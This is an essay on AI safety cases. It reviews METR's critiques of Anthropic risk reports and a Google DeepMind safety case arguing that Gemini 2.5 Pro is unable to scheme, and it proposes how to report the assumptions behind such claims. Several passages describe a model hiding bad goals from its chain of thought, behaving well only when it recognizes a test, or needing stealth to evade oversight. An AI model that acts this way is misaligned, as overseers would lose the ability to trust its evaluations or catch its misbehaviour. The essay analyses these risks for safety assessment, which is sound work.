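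This case strongly supports asking about assumptions one at a time. The developer had the relevant information and apparently answered in good faith, but found the problem only after a second question. The case also shows the limits of a checklist, since a reviewer with less time might have accepted the first answer. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one when it published the review. Anthropic's answers are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of the ten assumptions it confirmed.

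The revised assumption affected more than one of the three claims. METR thought that a model might hide bad goals without explicit planning, because training had made it a habit not to mention them. The second claim, which concerns complex tasks, does not rule this out. Much of the evidence for the third claim came from tests of the model's behaviour, and a model that recognizes a test without writing that it has done so could behave well only during tests. If training had taught the model to keep such things out of its chain of thought, the evidence for both the second and third claims would be weaker. A reader who treated the claims as independent safeguards would then underestimate the risk, as with any redundant system whose parts share a cause of failure.

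METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern. It listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. One minor problem was that Anthropic had not made clear which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

METR was more critical of a later report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people at the company used Opus 4.6. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In addition,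 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A further objection was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before then. Showing that a model can't do the whole job doesn't rule out a risk that begins when it can do half of it. This flaw was in the structure of the argument, so better survey data would not have fixed it.

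METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. After the model's release, METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The conclusion was therefore probably true, but METR's confidence in it came partly from evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

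### A safety case from Google DeepMind

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is in a test.
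2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that used methods from older safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about how much it depended on tests, but they found that important parts of the claim were undefined.

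Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included any single incident causing more than a billion dollars in losses. It also had not specified whether the safety case covered only the language model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release the model.

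The reviewers also questioned the first step. Google DeepMind had supported it with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least 2 billion dollars in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a faulty software installation at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than 460 million dollars.

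Neither case required stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of a billion dollars, so only the first example clearly counts as severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate action. The counterexample is still relevant because an AI that wanted to cause such damage could submit a similar change and disguise it as an ordinary mistake.

The argument has some redundancy, because its second step still holds if a model has only one of the two abilities, situational awareness and stealth. But a new model could gain both at once, which weakens this protection. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are actively working on abilities that underlie both, because those abilities also make a product more useful. The first step has no backup, because if severe harm doesn't require stealth, tests showing that a model lacks stealth don't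 rule out that harm.

For the same reason, the reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, but Google DeepMind did not include this. Its general policy was to test models at regular intervals. If the last tested model was far enough below a dangerous level, Google DeepMind assumed that any model developed before the next test would also stay below that level. This assumption depends on how fast abilities grow, and new training methods could make it false.

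Another concern was that one model could make a later one more dangerous. For example, a model that helps write security software might leave weaknesses in it, deliberately or by mistake, that a more capable successor could exploit. A safety case that covers only one model at a time omits this connection, just as a factored model omits the duct between two rooms.

### Is testing before release enough?

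*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes how AI researchers generally use safety cases. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and update it until the system goes out of service. Researchers working on advanced AI have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. The paper argues that such a case rests on the developer's failure to find problems, whereas an aircraft is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout the design.

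If the evidence comes only from tests of the finished model, the conclusion depends on the tests resembling actual use and on the model behaving the same way in both. Evidence about how the developer built the model, such as which dangerous material was left out of the training data, doesn't depend on the model's behaviour during tests, but it depends on other assumptions, such as that the filtering worked and that the model couldn't work out the missing information.

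Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate safety cases for different stages, such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They found a published example that used test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses "no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack. It gave no argument connecting the results to the claim, and that argument is where an author would normally have to state the assumptions.

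Their criticism mostly concerns researchers' proposals and sketches, not the reports companies use to make decisions. They also describe aviation rather favourably. Boeing assessed the 787's battery throughout its development, with tests, suppliers' analyses and several rounds of review, and still missed the assumption that mattered. Starting the assessment early gives engineers more chances to notice such a mistake, but someone still has to write the assumption down.

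Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share the worry about what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

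### Missing tolerance figures

Neither METR nor Barrett and colleagues report how wrong an assumption could be before a developer's conclusion failed. The main obstacle is that the conclusions aren't numerical. Calculating such a figure requires a limit on the risk and a way to calculate how the risk changes when an assumption fails. Boeing's documents for the 787 gave a limit of one fire in a billion flight hours and a predicted rate of venting. Dividing the limit by that rate gives a tolerance of one fire per hundred ventings. A conclusion that the risk is "very low" sets no such limit, and nobody can calculate how much more pressure on the chain of thought would turn a very low risk into a moderate one.

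Boeing's figure for venting was wrong by a factor of hundreds, so numbers alone would not have been enough. But because Boeing had given a figure, investigators could see within weeks of the first fires that something in the assessment had to be false. If a developer says only that a risk is very low, a single incident may not show whether the claim was wrong or the company was unlucky.

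## How should an AI safety claim state its dependence on assumptions?

An AI safety claim should list the assumptions it depends on and state, for each one, what happens to the risk if it is false, how far it can be violated before the claim fails, and how large a violation is realistic. It should also state how the developer tested the assumption and what would make them withdraw the claim. Each of the four proposals discussed here covers only part of this.

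### A bound with a scope

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as a bound, the assumptions behind it and a scope. The scope specifies the kinds of task, the model versions and how the agents are connected. If the developer updates a model or accepts a new kind of task, the certificate no longer applies, and someone has to repeat the tests.

One certification tool issues the weaker of two certificates unless the user states that the complete system was run, because a needlessly low bound is safer than a false one. A developer could treat any assumption this way, making the weaker claim unless they have defended the assumption. For two safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time, the developer would report a joint failure rate of up to 1 percent, not 0.01 percent, unless they had defended the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

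Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on treating tasks as independent. Failures in their data clustered slightly, which raised the variance of an average by at most 15 percent. They recalculated as if the increase were 50 percent, so that 717 tasks counted as 478, and the certified minimum for four agents fell from 41.2 to 38.5 percent. This is a good example for a report to follow, but the check would not have detected a fault at the model's provider that affected every task. It looked for links between tasks up to ten places apart, and the whole experiment ran within about four hours on one day.

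### One cause behind several pieces of evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The tree doesn't show whether evidence on different branches depends on the same person or instrument. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes engineers who discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. Every test that used it was suspect, and those tests supported claims throughout the tree.

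One proposal is to label each piece of evidence with who produced it, who approved it and when, and what equipment they used. A program then lowers the confidence in everything that shares a label and recalculates the confidence in the main claim. This was tried on an invented 105-node safety case for a train control system. The program flagged a reviewer's approval of a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and lowering the confidence in her approvals reduced the calculated confidence in the main claim by 68 percent.

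An AI developer could use the same method with different labels, such as which model graded the tests. If one model graded the tests of both safeguards, its mistakes affect both failure rates. But the list of possible labels is endless. Hobbs and colleagues also admit that a careless reviewer could defeat the check by waiting a couple of days and then approving a report without reading it.

### Searching for reasons the claim could fail

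In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend Assurance 2.0, their own method for safety cases. Each claim must follow logically from the claims below it, so the author must add a "side-claim" stating any condition a step depends on. Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific reasons a claim, a step or a piece of evidence might be wrong. The developer must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The argument is good enough when nobody can think of credible new information that would change the decision.

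In their view, current tests of AI models are far from this standard. Random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, give very low confidence because no theory connects the results to how the system behaves in use.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats independence as a side-claim with its own level of confidence. In one example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, the doubts of 5 and 10 percent multiply to 0.5 percent, which leaves 99.5 percent confidence. The assessors are only 90 percent sure of the independence, so they multiply 99.5 percent by 90 percent and get 89.5 percent.

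That result is too low, since testing alone gave 95 percent. The last multiplication treats all the evidence as worthless if the methods aren't independent. In the worst case, the automated analysis adds nothing and the 95 percent remains, so the overall confidence is at least

$$0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 99.05\%.$$

The uncertainty about independence therefore roughly doubles the doubt, from 0.5 to 0.95 percent, instead of multiplying it by 21. A report should state both how likely an assumption is to be true and how much of the claim still holds if it is false.

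Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The claim was that if a new type of attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. The seven days included one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. A side-claim was that there would be no delay between these steps. The defeaters included past attacks that had gone unnoticed for weeks, and evidence that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure.

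This small fragment has seven uncertain elements, all of which must hold. For 95 percent confidence in the whole, each element needs 99.27 percent confidence if the elements are independent, and 99.29 percent if nothing is known about how they depend on each other. Dependence makes little difference here, as in any series system with reliable parts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, but they consider multiplying the confidences right for this example because every element is necessary.

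Barrett and colleagues suggest three rounds of criticism, first by the team that wrote the safety case, then by other experts in the organization and finally by outsiders. Their template for the summary that executives read includes a line on what evidence could disprove the judgment.

### What to report for each assumption

Combined with the breakdown values that statisticians and control engineers use, these proposals suggest six items:

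- The assumption, worded so that it could turn out to be false, and the systems and uses it covers.
- The direction in which its failure would push the risk, and what would remain of the claim.
- The assumption's breakdown value.
- A benchmark, meaning the size of violation that people have measured in comparable systems.
- The test the developer ran, and how large a violation it could have missed.
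- The observation that would make the developer withdraw the claim.

Stating whether a false assumption would make the system more or less safe than claimed saves work. If it could only make the system safer, as when two agents in series tend to fail on the same tasks, the report needs no breakdown value for that assumption.

The scope of a safety claim is hard to state for a general-purpose model. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, point out that most work on safety cases for frontier models considers the model apart from any particular deployment, although the harm it can do depends on the system and the people around it. A developer can still name the deployments it has tested and limit the claim to them.

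### A specimen for two safeguards

This hypothetical report is about two filters that check an AI agent's commands. Its figures are all invented except the two benchmarks for overlap between the filters, which come from the experiments with image-recognition networks and with agents running the same language model.

> With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands gets past both filters. This claim covers the current versions of both filters, used for a coding agent on the company's internal servers. Any update ends the claim until the developer repeats the tests. In those tests, both filters checked the same 7,000 unsafe commands, 20 from each of 350 scenarios. Each filter missed 70, and no command got past both.

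| | Overlap between the filters | Independence of the test commands | Similarity of use to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The filters rarely miss the same command | Results within a scenario are almost unrelated | No kind of command is much more common in use |
| If it is false | More commands get past both filters | The bound is too low | The risk rises if hard commands become more common |
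| Breakdown value | Correlation of 0.091 | Correlation of 0.07 | 2.3 times as common |
| Benchmark | 0.60 and 0.92 | 0.02, from each filter's own misses | 1.6 times, the largest change in a six-month pilot |
| Test | The joint run, which limits the correlation to about 0.03 | Comparison of misses within and between scenarios | None before release, then a monthly check of the logs |
| The developer withdraws the claim if | Auditors find at least four commands that got past both filters among the first 1,000 unsafe ones in use | New tests show a correlation above 0.02 | Any kind becomes more than 1.6 times as common |

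The benchmarks for overlap show why the developer had to run the filters together. At a correlation of 0.60, about 1 in 170 unsafe commands would get past both. The joint run replaces this guess with a measured upper bound on that rate of 1 in 2,300.

That bound relies on the other two assumptions, which share the same slack. If both are violated up to their benchmarks, the bound rises to 0.094 percent, just below the limit of 0.1 percent. With 6,000 test commands, each violation would still have been within its breakdown value, but together they would have raised the bound to 0.11 percent. The developer therefore withdraws the claim when either violation exceeds its benchmark, without waiting for it to reach its breakdown value.

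The auditors' threshold rarely causes a false alarm. If exactly 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands gets past both filters, there is a 2 percent chance that four or more of the first 1,000 will get past. If the filters always miss the same commands, that chance is 99 percent.

### Can the numbers mislead?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that nine could give implausible results. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. They worried that a calculation that looked rigorous could lead decision-makers to trust a bad argument. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of 19 practitioners interviewed for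 another study viewed such methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so an argument with an almost certainly incomplete list of hazards would never reach that step. This answers the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples instead.

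A better reply is that the kind of report proposed here doesn't need an overall confidence in the argument. A breakdown value is calculated and isn't anyone's degree of belief. The 0.091 in the specimen, for example, follows from the filters' failure rates and the limit, so a critic can recalculate it. Hobbs and colleagues similarly report only how much confidence changes, because they don't trust its absolute level.

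Avoiding numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. To illustrate the risks of relying on numbers, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk while engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold.

### Assumptions that nobody lists

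A list of assumptions can include only those that someone has noticed, and Boeing's reviewers didn't notice the one that mattered for the 787's battery. Searching for defeaters, inviting outsiders and labelling shared causes should all help find more assumptions, but no method can show that the list is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that allows for a mistaken argument. If the argument is right with probability $P$, the overall risk is

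$$R = P\,R_{\text{right}} + (1-P)\,R_{\text{wrong}}.$$

We assume that the specimen's risk is 0.094 percent if the argument is right, and 1 percent if it is wrong because the filters always miss the same commands. The overall risk then stays within 0.1 percent only if the chance that the argument is wrong is at most about 0.6 percent. Nobody could justify such a low figure for assumptions they haven't thought of, so the formula is more useful for showing how small that chance must be than for estimating the risk.

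The best reply is to watch for failures as well as for violated assumptions. The auditors in the specimen would notice too many commands getting past both filters, even if nobody had listed the cause. This works for failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive, but it isn't a good reply for a catastrophe that must never happen even once.

Sometimes a developer can change the design so that fewer assumptions matter. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor. If its core doesn't contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion, nobody has to estimate the chance that a meltdown would cause one. Such a physical limit is harder to find for a general-purpose language model.

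### Assumptions without a scale

Many assumptions about language models have no agreed unit. For example, a developer may assume that a model can't tell tests from real use, or that training hasn't taught it to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. A report can give the direction of the risk for both, but not a breakdown value.

A developer could try to create a scale by training copies of the model with increasing penalties for mentioning cheating, then reporting the penalty at which monitors begin to miss the cheating. The copies might not behave like the released model, though, and the same penalty could have a different effect in another company's training.

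Barrett and colleagues suggest defining the harm more precisely, for instance by naming the largest acceptable probability of losing more than a certain sum. This would give the claim a limit, but it wouldn't show how a violated assumption changes the risk. This objection has no good reply yet. The report should state that the assumption has no known scale and describe what evidence against it the developer would accept. An invented number would be worse, because readers might compare it with real measurements.

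### Who chooses the benchmark?

A developer can often find a benchmark that makes a tolerance look generous. When Bhardwaj and colleagues paired Mistral Small with Grok 4.5, both agents failed on 29 percent of the tasks where at least one did, compared with 90 percent for two copies of Mistral Small. A developer could cite the 29 percent as a sign that the failures are nearly independent. A critic could argue the opposite from the odds ratio, which was about 1,500 for the mixed pair and 784 for the two copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing the odds ratios because the agents' failure rates were so different.

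Developers can limit this freedom by choosing the measure and the comparison before they see the results. Bhardwaj and colleagues did so, but then emphasized a different measure after seeing the data. They disclosed the change and reported all five measures they had calculated, so readers can check that the original measure leads to the same main conclusion. Letting an outside reviewer choose the benchmark would offer stronger protection, but the reviewer would have few benchmarks to choose from so far, because few researchers have measured how often AI safeguards fail together.

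A developer could also fill in all six items without letting them influence any decision. This would be another form of "paper safety", which a review highlighted as a problem after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues, who cite that review, add that industries adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, not because of conclusive evidence that it works. There is no such evidence for the six items either. Withdrawal conditions are probably the hardest item to treat as a formality, if people outside the company can see whether they have been met.
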